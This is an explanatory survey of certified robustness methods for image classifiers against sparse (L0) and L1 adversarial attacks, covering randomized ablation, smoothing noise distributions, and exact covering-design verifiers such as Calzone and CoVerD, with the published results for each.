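Take any set of e pixels and make two copies with it, one from the clean image and one from the attacked image. If the set contains none of the changed pixels, the two copies are identical and get the same vote. Only a set that contains a changed pixel can produce a different vote. Of the C(d, e) possible sets, C(d − k, e) avoid all k changed pixels, so the attack can affect at most this fraction of the votes:

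D = 1 − C(d − k, e) / C(d, e)

In the worst case, the winning class loses all of these votes. If its share was above 1/2 + D before the attack, it still has more than half afterwards, so no other class can overtake it. The proof holds regardless of the colours of the changed pixels or what the attacker knows about the network.

On MNIST, where d = 784, Levine and Feizi get their best results with e = 45. One changed pixel appears in 5.7% of the copies. For k = 8 changed pixels, D ≈ 0.38, so the winning share must exceed about 88%. For k = 11, D ≈ 0.48 and the share must exceed about 98%. For k = 12, D ≈ 0.51 and the required share is more than 100%, so no image can have a certified radius above 11 at this setting, however good the base classifier is.

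If the candidate wins 9,000 of the 10,000 votes, the lower bound on its true share is about 89.5%. Certifying k = 8 requires 87.8% and certifying k = 9 requires 91.4%, so the certified radius is 8. If the defender had classified only 100 copies and the candidate had won 90, the lower bound would be about 84% and the radius 6.

The majority condition is stricter than necessary when the other votes are spread over many classes. The prediction also holds if the winner's share minus D exceeds the runner-up's share plus D. Suppose the top class for an ImageNet image gets 60% of the votes and no other class gets more than 10%, with e = 1,000 of the image's 50,176 pixels kept. Ignoring sampling error, the majority condition certifies the prediction against changes to 5 pixels, and the comparison with the runner-up certifies it against changes to 14.

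### How many pixels to keep

Keeping more pixels makes each copy easier to classify but also more likely to contain a changed pixel. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The median certificate is the largest k at which at least half of all test images have a certificate for the correct class. The last column gives the largest k for which D stays below 1/2.

| Dataset | Pixels kept (e) | Clean accuracy | Median certificate | Largest possible certificate |
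|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 74.90% | 0 | 52 |
| MNIST | 20 | 90.29% | 3 | 26 |
| MNIST | 45 | 96.72% | 8 | 11 |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.75% | 4 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.41% | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.25% | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.22% | 4 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 52.75% | 0 | 69 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.00% | 16 | 34 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.50% | 11 | 17 |

If ablation keeps only a few pixels, the base classifier makes too many mistakes for the correct class to get a large majority of the votes. Keeping many pixels makes the votes nearly unanimous, but it lowers the maximum number of altered pixels that can be certified.

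Clean accuracy on MNIST is only about 2.4 points lower than an ordinary network's. On CIFAR-10, it drops nearly 15 points from 93.02% at e = 75, and the best median certificate is slightly smaller than on MNIST. Levine and Feizi suggest that CIFAR-10 images are more vulnerable to L0 attacks because they are detailed but small, so each pixel carries a lot of information. The base classifier also overfits badly. At e = 75, it correctly labels 99.33% of hidden-pixel copies of training images but 74.08% of those of test images, even though it almost never sees the same copy twice.

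At e = 1,000, ImageNet accuracy also falls about 15 points from 76.15%, although Levine and Feizi tested only 400 images. The ImageNet medians mostly reflect misclassified images, which count as having no certificate. Among images with a certificate for the correct class, the median is 63 pixels at e = 500, 33 at e = 1,000 and 16 at e = 2,000. The last two figures are one pixel below the ceiling, so for a typical correctly classified image, the counting argument limits the certificate more than the network does.

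On CIFAR-10, the attack tests in earlier sections usually allow k = 20. Certifying even one image at that budget requires e ≤ 34, and at e = 25 the clean accuracy is 68.41%. The voting classifier therefore cannot be certified at the standard test budget without losing about a quarter of the original accuracy.

### The certificate and actual attacks

Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with the Pointwise Attack. They took the best of ten restarts on each of 275 images and counted an attack as successful if the classifier declined to answer. The median attack had to change 31 pixels. Schott and colleagues, who introduced the attack, had reported a median of 9 pixels for an undefended network and 22 for the best earlier defence, which uses generative models.

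The median size of the smallest successful attack is therefore more than 8 pixels, according to the certificates, and at most 31, according to the attack. The figure of 31 is probably an overestimate, because the Pointwise Attack was not designed for voting classifiers and each of its queries took 10,000 runs of the base classifier. The heavy computation also explains the small number of images. Levine and Feizi chose this attack partly because the vote has no gradient, but an adaptive attacker could average the base classifier's gradients over many randomly ablated copies of the image.

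### Replacing pixels at random

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) derived L0 guarantees from a different kind of randomness. Its scheme keeps each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a random other value. The median certificate was 4 pixels on MNIST, compared with 8 for ablation. On ImageNet, where Lee and colleagues counted colour channels separately, it was one channel of one pixel, compared with 16 whole pixels for ablation.

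Random replacement does worse than ablation because the network cannot distinguish genuine values from replaced ones. Levine and Feizi quantify this for an ImageNet photograph, counting each channel separately as Lee and colleagues do. To certify the photograph against one changed value with a winning share of 59.6%, random replacement can keep each value with a probability of 10%, and ablation can keep 9.6% of the values. If all images were equally likely, an ablated copy would carry about 116,000 bits of information about the original, compared with about 51,000 under random replacement. Real images are far from equally likely, so these figures only illustrate the difference.

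### Better bounds, and certificates for the top three classes

In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove that for k = 1 predicted class, the ablation certificate that compares the top class with the runner-up is tight, apart from a rounding step. At any budget above the certified one, some base classifier with the same bounds on its vote shares would lose its majority or end in a tie. The rounding step relies on every vote share being a whole multiple of 1/C(d, e), and it makes a negligible difference because C(d, e) is enormous.

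A larger improvement came from the statistics. Levine and Feizi bounded only the winner's share and assumed that all the remaining votes might belong to the runner-up. Jia and colleagues estimated bounds for every class at once. They tested 500 images from each dataset, with 100,000 copies per image and a 0.1% chance of error, keeping 50 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. The table gives certified accuracy for a single prediction:

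| Method | CIFAR-10, k = 1 | CIFAR-10, k = 5 | ImageNet, k = 1 | ImageNet, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, converted from L2 | 11.8% | 0.0% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| Random replacement | 18.8% | 0.0% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Ablation, bound on the winner only | 70.4% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 58.6% |
| Ablation, bounds on every class | 74.6% | 63.6% | 63.4% | 60.8% |

Many services return several likely labels, so Jia and colleagues also certify that the correct class stays among the top few. An attack can remove at most D from the correct class's share and give at most D to its rivals, but to push the correct class out of the top three, it has to lift three rivals above it. Write q₃ ≤ q₂ ≤ q₁ for the three largest rival shares and p for the correct class's share. The class stays in the top three if p − D is larger than at least one of these quantities:

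q₃ + D,  (q₃ + q₂ + D)/2,  (q₃ + q₂ + q₁ + D)/3

The fractions appear because the attacker must divide the same extra votes among several rivals, and the weakest rival's share cannot exceed their average. For example, if p is 35% and the rivals have 25%, 20% and 10%, the correct class is sure to stay in first place only while D is below 5%, but is sure to stay in the top three while D is below 13.3%. On an ImageNet picture with e = 1,000, these limits correspond to 2 and 7 changed pixels.

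The certified radius for several classes is at most one pixel short of the best possible. At k = 5, certified accuracy for the top three classes was 78.0% on CIFAR-10 and 69.2% on ImageNet. Converting an L2 certificate for the top three classes to L0 gave 0.4% and 9.0%.

### Noise for data that is mostly zeros

Random replacement also fails when most of the input is zero. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, give the example of a citation network with 2,810 documents and about six links per document. If the noise flips each possible link with a probability of 1%, it adds about 28 random links per document, far more than the real ones. They therefore use one probability, p₊, for turning a 0 into a 1, and a much larger one, p₋, for turning a 1 into a 0.

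Suppose the winning class has 90% of the votes and the attacker turns one 0 into a 1. With a single flip probability of 0.1, 90% of the noisy copies show a 0 at that position before the attack and 10% do afterwards. In the worst case, all the winner's votes come from copies that show a 0, so its share could drop to 10%. With p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, 99% of the copies show a 0 before the attack and 60% do afterwards. In the same worst case, the winner keeps 0.9 × 0.6/0.99, or about 54.5%, of the votes, so the prediction holds.

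For larger attacks, the certificate groups the possible copies by how much more likely they are under the clean input than under the attacked one. It then assumes the worst case, in which the winning class's votes come from the groups that lose the most probability. Positions the attacker doesn't change have no effect on these likelihoods, so an attack on r positions of a binary input needs only r + 1 groups. In Lee and colleagues' calculation, the number of groups could grow with the square of the input size, which is impractical for a large graph.

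Bojchevski and colleagues compared the methods against attacks on document features, using a graph neural network that classifies each document from its features and links. With p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, the average certificate covered 9.99 deletions or 3.38 additions. With a single flip probability or with ablation, it covered about two changes of either kind. A true L0 guarantee has to cover every mixture of additions and deletions, so it cannot exceed the figure for additions. Colour photographs would gain much less from separate probabilities because they contain few exact zeros.

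*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies similar noise to text, smoothing classifiers by replacing tokens (words or parts of words) at random or by masking them as ablation does. With random replacement, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified L0 radius of 2.02 on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The paper finds its certificates relatively close to human estimates of how much of a request can change before its meaning does. Changing two words can reverse the meaning of a short sentence, so a much larger radius would not always be desirable.

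### The cost of voting

Levine and Feizi run the network 11,000 times for each certified image, and Jia and colleagues run it 100,000 times. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) reply that the copies are independent, so a defender can spread them over any number of graphics processors, each with only enough memory for the network. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. A defender who accepts a smaller radius can also use fewer copies, as the example with 100 votes shows.

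Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, save computation by weakening the guarantee. They run the computationally intensive certificate on a few hundred clean images and use the results to set a confidence threshold for a faster test that needs only one noisy copy of an image. At deployment, the test accepts an image if the network's confidence on that copy exceeds the threshold. The guarantee sets a limit, such as 5%, on how often the test accepts a prediction that an attack has changed. This limit holds on average over future images, not for each image.

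On ImageNet, at an L2 radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified correct predictions for 56.1% of images, using 2,000 network runs per image. The faster test certified 48.5% with 51 runs per image, 50 of them used to choose the label. The gap was wider at a radius of 0.5, where ordinary smoothing certified 47.6% and the faster test 28.0%. Running the full certificate whenever the faster test rejects an image avoids this loss, but at the smaller radius it still took 829 runs per image on average.

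Zargarbashi and colleagues tested L2 attacks and insertions into text, not L0 attacks on images. Their simplest calibration would not transfer well to ablation. An L0 attack can raise the rate of false approvals by up to D, so the threshold would have to keep that rate below 5% − D on clean images. On MNIST with e = 45, D is 5.7% for a single pixel, which already exceeds the 5% limit. On ImageNet with e = 1,000, the method could cover at most two pixels. A variant that samples more heavily during calibration might cover more. An average guarantee is also a weak defence against an attacker who can choose which images to submit, since the error rate for some classes may be well above 5%.

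### When the classifier declines to answer

The proof uses the true vote shares, but a deployed classifier can only estimate them from a sample. It abstains if the two leading classes are too close to separate at the chosen confidence. Abstentions are rare on clean images. Levine and Feizi report rates of 0.45% on MNIST at e = 45 and 0.93% on CIFAR-10 at e = 75, and they count abstentions as errors.

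An attacker can make the classifier abstain more often, even within the certified radius. If an image's true vote share is 90%, it stays at or above 52% under any eight-pixel attack at e = 45. With 10,000 votes, 52% is four standard errors above one half, so the classifier will almost always answer. With 1,000 votes, the gap is only 1.3 standard errors, and at 95% confidence the classifier would abstain about three times in four. A defender who certifies an image with many copies but classifies incoming images with few may therefore see many abstentions, even if there are no wrong answers.

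The 5% chance of error also applies to each image separately, so in a large test set some certificates may overstate the radius. Levine and Feizi repeated their main MNIST and ImageNet tests with 100,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, and the median certificates stayed the same.

### What a certificate does not protect against

A certificate proves that the classifier's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer would receive a certificate for every input. An image that has already been attacked can also receive a certificate for the wrong class. In a test set, the defender knows the right labels and can discard such cases, but a deployed system has no labels.

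A certificate on an incoming image is still useful if the attacker really can change only a limited number of pixels. Suppose the image has a certified radius of 8 and the attacker could have changed at most eight pixels. The original image then lies within the radius, so the attack did not change the classifier's answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning but object that the certificate cannot show that the attacker kept to the limit, and that people who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other precautions.

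Attackers may have no reason to keep to an L0 limit. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel, for example, can easily change more than eight pixels.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker, who can skip searching within the certified radius. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This would hinder an attacker who can only submit images, but one with the network's weights can run the vote and compute the radius independently.

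## Certificates against L1 attacks from added noise

An L1 attacker may change every coordinate slightly. Randomized ablation cannot certify anything against such an attack, because every copy of the image then contains a changed pixel. Adding random noise to each coordinate works better, because the noise can hide a small change in any of them. The shape of the noise determines how many votes the attacker can still shift.

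### Laplace noise

Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the first certificate of this kind in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Differential privacy adds enough noise to published statistics that one person's data hardly affects them. Their network adds Laplace or Gaussian noise in one layer and predicts the class with the highest average score over many noisy runs. The amount of noise is proportional to the attack size they want to resist and to how strongly the layers before the noise can amplify a change in the input.

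Teng and colleagues later found the exact radius for Laplace noise on the input. The density of this noise is proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/λ), so it falls by a factor of e whenever the L1 size of the noise grows by λ. If the winning class has a share p of the votes, no change with an L1 size below

r = −λ log( 2(1 − p) )

can alter the prediction. To see why, suppose an attack moves the image by an L1 distance r. Any given noisy copy becomes at most e^(r/λ) times as likely as before, so the combined share of the other classes grows by at most that factor. The winner keeps its majority as long as (1 − p)e^(r/λ) is below 1/2. With λ = 0.71 and p = 90%, the other classes would have to grow fivefold, from 10% to 50%, and this takes an attack of size 0.71 × log 5, or about 1.14.

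### Uniform noise and the overlap of two boxes

Lee and colleagues derived an L1 certificate for noise that is uniform between −λ and λ in each coordinate. The noisy copies of an image are then spread evenly over a box with sides of length 2λ. An attack δ shifts this box. Copies in the overlap of the old and new boxes are as likely after the attack as before it, so they contribute the same votes. The winning class can lose votes only in the part of the old box that the new one doesn't cover.

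Along coordinate i, the two boxes share a length of 2λ − |δᵢ|. As long as no coordinate moves by more than 2λ, the overlap as a fraction of the box is therefore

(1 − |δ₁|/2λ) × (1 − |δ₂|/2λ) × … × (1 − |δ_d|/2λ) ≥ 1 − ‖δ‖₁/2λ

With λ = 1, for example, moving one coordinate by 0.3 and another by 0.1 leaves an overlap of 0.85 × 0.95, or 80.75%. Moving a single coordinate by 0.4 leaves exactly 80%, so the attacker does best by concentrating the budget. In the worst case, the winner loses every vote outside the overlap. It still has a majority if p − r/2λ is above 1/2, which gives the radius

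r = 2λ(p − 1/2)

Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only λ. Lee and colleagues considered this inadequate. They used the uniform case mainly to illustrate their method and ran no experiments with it.

### Which noise certifies more

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) tested several noise distributions in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, and uniform noise worked best for L1. The table applies the formulas to noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate (λ = √3 for uniform noise and λ = 1/√2 for Laplace noise). Gaussian noise has the same radius for L1 as for L2, because the worst L2 attack can change a single coordinate, and such a change has the same size in both norms.

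| Winning share | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 99% | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |

Uniform noise certifies more than Laplace noise up to a winning share of about 94%, and less above it. Which one does better in practice therefore depends on how confident the votes are. Yang and colleagues trained networks at many noise levels and took the best certified accuracy at each radius, using 100,000 copies per image and a 0.1% chance of error:

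| Dataset and noise | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 39% | 28% |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 43% | 39% |

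Stability training also penalises the network for giving different outputs on clean and noisy copies of the same input. It helps most at large radii. Pre-training on a reduced version of ImageNet further raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 4, to 33%.

Uniform noise certifies larger radii than Laplace noise because a defender can choose the noise level. To certify a larger radius, the defender can either make the votes more unanimous or add more noise and accept a smaller majority, and the second seems to work better. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with uniform noise. Without stability training, at the best noise levels for radii from 0.5 to 4, an image needs a winning share of only 75 to 86% of the votes. At those shares, the uniform formula gives a larger radius than the Laplace one.

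Yang and colleagues also give a geometric reason. If the noise is uniform over some region, an attack shifts that region, and the damage it can do depends on how much of the original region the shifted copy leaves uncovered. They prove that, among regions of equal volume, a cube aligned with the coordinate axes keeps this uncovered part smallest for the worst very small L1 attack. Physicists study the same kind of problem in crystals, which settle into shapes with the least surface energy. A related theorem covers non-uniform noise and shows that cube-shaped noise gives the largest radius for images whose winning share is barely above one half. It does not cover confident predictions, where Laplace noise has its advantage. They also tried other distributions with cube-shaped contours, which matched uniform noise but did not beat it.

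The radii are about the same size on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet pictures have far more coordinates. Yang and colleagues prove that a certificate that uses only the vote shares cannot have a radius that grows with the number of coordinates, whatever the noise, if the votes must be able to distinguish any two inputs at least a fixed L1 distance apart. Collecting more information about the base classifier could get around this limit, but the one such algorithm they discuss is about 100 times slower.

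### Using the valid pixel range

Under uniform noise, the worst-case attack changes only one coordinate. For radii above 1 this attack is impossible, since changing a pixel value by more than 1 takes it outside the valid range. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, derive certificates that exclude such attacks. They report significantly larger certified L1 radii with the same classifiers and noise.

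The overlap formula gives a rough idea of how much the limit on pixel values helps the defender. With λ = 6.06 and an attack of size 4, moving one coordinate by 4 would leave an overlap of 67.0%, while moving four coordinates by 1 leaves 70.9%. The winning share required for a certificate therefore falls from 83.0% to 79.1%. The gain is larger when the noise is narrower relative to the radius.

### Splitting noise

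Levine and Feizi replaced the added noise with a random threshold in each coordinate. The parameter λ again sets how much the noise hides. For λ of at least 0.5, they make a copy as follows:

1. For each coordinate, draw a threshold s uniformly between 0 and 2λ.
2. If s is below 1, it splits the range from 0 to 1 into two parts. Replace the coordinate's value with the midpoint of the part that contains it.
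3. If s is 1 or more, it does not split the range. Replace the value with 0.5, which reveals nothing about the original.

For example, a value of 0.3 becomes 0.3 with a threshold of 0.6, 0.6 with a threshold of 0.2, and 0.5 with a threshold of 1.7. For λ below 0.5, the thresholds repeat at intervals of 2λ, so the range has more than two parts.

Suppose the attacker raises the 0.3 to 0.5. The copy changes at that pixel only if the threshold lies between those two values, which has a probability of 0.2/(2λ). The probability that the copy changes anywhere in the image is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). The other copies are identical before and after the attack, like copies in randomized ablation that contain no changed pixel. The prediction is stable within a radius of λ(p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the winner's and runner-up's shares of the votes. If the runner-up has all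 the remaining votes, this equals the radius for uniform noise.

The sum is an upper limit on the probability whether or not the thresholds in different coordinates are independent. The corresponding limit for added noise can fail without independence, as Levine and Feizi show with two coordinates that always receive the same noise. The points (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) are 0.4 apart in L1. Equal noise never changes the difference between the coordinates, which is 0.6 for the first point and 0.2 for the second. A base classifier that checks whether the difference exceeds 0.4 therefore gives one answer on every noisy copy of the first point and the opposite answer on every copy of the second. The vote for the first answer drops from 100% to 0%, although the formula for independent noise with λ = 0.5 limits the shift to 40 percentage points. With splitting noise and one shared threshold, the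 copies differ only if the threshold falls between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, which happens 40% of the time.

### An exact vote over finitely many copies

The thresholds don't have to be independent, so a single random number can determine all of them. Levine and Feizi fix an arbitrary offset for each coordinate before training. To make a copy, they draw one base threshold, add each coordinate's offset and wrap the result around at 2λ. Every threshold is still uniform between 0 and 2λ, so the proof applies even if the attacker knows the offsets.

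Image files store each value on one of 256 levels, so all thresholds between the same two adjacent levels have the same effect. This leaves 2λ × 255 possible base thresholds. At the highest noise level tested, λ ≈ 6.06, there are 3,091 of them, and the classifier can run on every one. The vote shares are then exact, so the certificate has no chance of error. With independent thresholds for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, an exact vote would require 3,091 to the power of 3,072 copies.

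The offsets are necessary for accuracy. At this noise level, a threshold splits the range in only about 8% of cases. If all coordinates shared one threshold, about 92% of copies would be plain grey regardless of the image. With random offsets, each copy keeps some information about the image at about 8% of its coordinates. Three random sets of offsets gave CIFAR-10 results within 0.65 percentage points of each other, so the choice of offsets hardly matters.

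The exact vote took 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, compared with 13.44 seconds for uniform noise with 100,000 samples. It also certified more of the 10,000 test images. The table again uses the best noise level for each radius:

| Noise | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 58.43% | 43.16% | 25.98% | 17.12% |
| Uniform with stability training | 60.36% | 47.08% | 38.55% | 27.12% |
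| Splitting | 63.07% | 51.33% | 42.66% | 33.64% |
| Splitting with stability training | 61.04% | 49.39% | 42.67% | 36.46% |

At moderate noise levels, most of the gain comes from exact counting. It gives every class's share of the votes, so it can certify an image even when the top class has less than half of them. At high noise levels, the main benefit is that images with splitting noise are easier for the network to classify. With uniform noise and λ = 1.5, any noisy value between −0.5 and 1.5 could have come from any original value, so the network has to learn to ignore that range, whereas with splitting noise it only has to ignore the value 0.5. Levine and Feizi tried adding a denoising network to the classifier for uniform noise, but a gap remained.

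Splitting noise also beat uniform noise on ImageNet at all three noise levels tested. Stability training helped less with splitting noise than with uniform noise. On CIFAR-10 it added about three points at radius 4, but clean accuracy at that setting was 54.96% instead of 65.40%.

A radius of 4 is small for a sparse attack. Turning one colour pixel from black to white is an L1 change of 3, so the certificate covers one fully changed pixel but not two. At radius 3, which is enough for a single pixel, splitting noise certifies 42.67% of CIFAR-10 images. Ablation certified 74.6% against one changed pixel in Jia and colleagues' tests. Ablation is therefore the better choice against a few badly altered pixels, while the L1 certificate suits small changes spread over many coordinates.

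The certified radii are also well below the budget of 12 that is common in L1 adversarial training. A radius cannot exceed λ, so certifying any image at 12 would require about twice the highest noise level that Levine and Feizi tested. At that budget, the evidence for L1 robustness on CIFAR-10 comes from measured accuracy under attack.

### Deterministic certificates without noise, and several norms at once

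Some certificates use the structure of the network instead of a vote. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, is linear within each region where no unit switches on or off. In such a region, the L1 distance to the boundary between two classes is the gap between their scores divided by the largest absolute weight in their difference. If the winning score leads another by 3 and that weight is 1.5, an L1 attack needs a size of at least 2 to close the gap. The prediction is guaranteed not to change until the attack reaches the nearest such boundary or the edge of the region, whichever is closer.

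In 2018, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein proposed training networks to increase the distance from each training image to the decision boundary and to the edge of the surrounding region in which the network is linear. The resulting certificate doesn't need noise or voting, but a large network has so many small linear regions that the nearest edge is usually very close to the image. Yang and colleagues noted in 2020 that no certified defence of this general kind scaled to practical networks.

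*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) uses randomized smoothing to certify robustness under several norms at once, drawing on the Gaussian certificate for L2 and the uniform one for L1. A Gaussian L2 radius of 1 also covers every L1 attack of size 1, because a change's L2 norm is never larger than its L1 norm. But an L1 radius of 4 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an L2 radius of only 4/√3,072, or about 0.07, because an L2 attack can spread over all 3,072 coordinates. Uniform noise is therefore a poor choice for a defender who needs both guarantees, even though it certifies more under L1.

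### Rounding errors and faster certificates

Certificates from added noise can be false in practice because their proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show how to exploit this to obtain false certificates on CIFAR-10. Their corrected procedure runs at about the same speed for images with a fixed set of levels. It gave very similar certificates to the usual procedure on the classifiers they tested, so rounding probably has little effect on published results for ordinary networks. The exact vote with splitting noise largely avoids the problem because it requires only that the network give the same answer for identical copies.

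In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) avoid many of the network runs by replacing most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities. "Laplace" here refers to an approximation method, not to Laplace noise. They claim stronger certified robustness than ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, without training the network on noisy images, and say the method cuts the computation per image almost tenfold. On the Jetson Orin Nano and Raspberry Pi 4, two small devices, they report speedups of up to 494 times. The method builds on the L2 guarantees of randomized smoothing, but an L2 radius also holds for L1 attacks of the same size, so its certificates would cover small L1 attacks too.

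## Exact verification by searching over sets of pixels

Given a network, an image and a number k, an exact verifier searches until it has either proved that no change to k pixels alters the predicted class or found a change that does. It works on an ordinary network that runs once per image, whereas randomized ablation certifies a vote over thousands of altered copies of the image. So far, exact verification is practical only for small networks and a few pixels.

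In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) call it infeasible to check every group of k pixels separately when k is greater than two. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels but about 2.4 × 10¹² groups of five. Calzone, a verifier that Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented at the programming conference SPLASH in 2023, instead checks much larger sets of pixels. Each successful check proves robustness to changes in any k pixels inside the set.

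### Covering every group of pixels

Calzone checks a set by letting all its pixels vary at once over their valid values, with the rest of the image fixed. The program GPUPoly then bounds the network's calculations above and below by linear functions of the input, which gives a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over each other class. If all these lower bounds are positive, no attack within the set can succeed, including any attack on only k of its pixels. A lower bound of zero or less is inconclusive, because the linear functions are approximate and the true lead may be larger.

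The sets must together contain every group of k pixels. A family of equally large sets with this property is a covering design. Suppose an image has six pixels and k = 2, which gives 15 pairs. Three sets of four pixels cover them all:

{1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5, 6}

Each set contains six pairs, which makes 18 in total, and the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} each appear twice. Two sets could cover at most 12 of the 15 distinct pairs, so three is the minimum. If all three checks succeed, the prediction is safe against any change to two pixels.

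The savings are much greater on a real image. The table shows how many sets an MNIST image needs at k = 5 if no group appears twice. Actual designs overlap somewhat, so they need more sets.

| Pixels in each set | Groups of five in each set | Least possible number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 million | 1,150,000 |
| 100 | 75 million | 32,400 |
| 200 | 2.5 billion | 960 |

Larger sets require fewer checks, but each check is more likely to fail because all the pixels in the set can change at once.

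### Splitting the sets that fail

If a check fails, Calzone covers the failed set with smaller sets and checks those. In the six-pixel example, suppose that {1, 2, 3, 4} fails. Each of its six pairs lies in {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} or {1, 3, 4}, so three more checks may be enough. If one of these smaller sets also fails, Calzone checks its three pairs separately.

The running time depends heavily on the choice of set sizes, so Calzone plans them for each image before it starts. According to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), it draws 400 random sets of each size it considers, and records how often the check succeeds and how long it takes. It then uses dynamic programming, which solves the problem for small sets first and reuses the answers for larger ones. In simplified form, the expected time to settle a set of s pixels is

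T(s) = t(s) + (1 − p(s)) × the minimum over smaller sizes r of [ N(s, r) × T(r) ]

where t(s) is the time for one check, p(s) is the share of checks that succeed and N(s, r) is the number of sets of size r needed to cover a set of size s. The size r that gives the minimum becomes the plan for splitting sets of size s.

For example, suppose half of all 100-pixel sets succeed at k = 5. Covering the image with them takes at least 32,400 checks, and covering each failed set with 50-pixel sets takes at least 36 more, for a total of about 616,000. Starting with 50-pixel sets would take 1,150,000. The simplified formula underestimates the number of checks a little, because small sets taken from a failed set are more likely to fail than random ones.

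### Settling the smallest sets exactly

Calzone can't split a set of exactly k pixels any further. If the check fails on such a set, it turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a system of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The layers of a ReLU network are linear except for the units, which output y = max(0, z) for an input z. If z is known to lie between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, four inequalities and a variable a that must be 0 or 1 describe the unit exactly:

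y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

With a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z. A unit whose input cannot change sign does not need the extra variable a, so tight bounds on the units make the program easier to solve.

The solver looks for values of the k pixels at which another class scores at least as high as the predicted one. If it finds some, the resulting image is adversarial and the search ends. If it proves that none exist, the set is safe.

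This last step makes the verifier complete, meaning that given enough time it proves every robust image robust. Without it, the approximate linear bounds could leave some robust images unproved however long the search ran. Completeness has limited practical use if the search would take years, so published experiments set a time limit and count the images that a verifier settles within it.

### Sets of different sizes

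Calzone needs very many sets for larger budgets, and building a good design takes time and memory. Its successor, CoVerD, allows the first round of sets to vary in size. Such sets are easy to make by adapting a known design for more points than the image has pixels. If the image in the earlier example had only five pixels, deleting pixel 6 from each set would leave {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 5}, which still cover all ten pairs. A design with equal sizes would have to add a fourth pixel to the two smaller sets, which would make them harder to verify.

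CoVerD chooses among many candidate families without building them all. It predicts the distribution of set sizes in each candidate from formulas for their mean and variance, then uses the sampled success rates and times to estimate how long the search would take with each family. CoVerD picks the family with the lowest estimate and generates its sets one at a time during the search, so it never stores the whole family, and several GPUs can share the work.

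*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* reports that CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at k = 4 and 5.1 times as fast at k = 5. CoVerD also completed some proofs at k = 6 within 42 minutes. These experiments used eight GPUs and allowed up to five hours per image.

### Using the pixel budget inside each set

To rule out attacks on five pixels in a 100-pixel set, both verifiers try to prove that the prediction holds even if all 100 change, which is more than they need. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced this check with one that allows at most k pixels in the set to change. For a linear function, the worst such attack changes the k pixels that can do the most damage, so the new bound subtracts only the k largest amounts of damage instead of all 100. A linear function has the same worst case over the L0 set as over its convex hull, the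 smallest convex set that contains it, so the bound loses no precision at this step.

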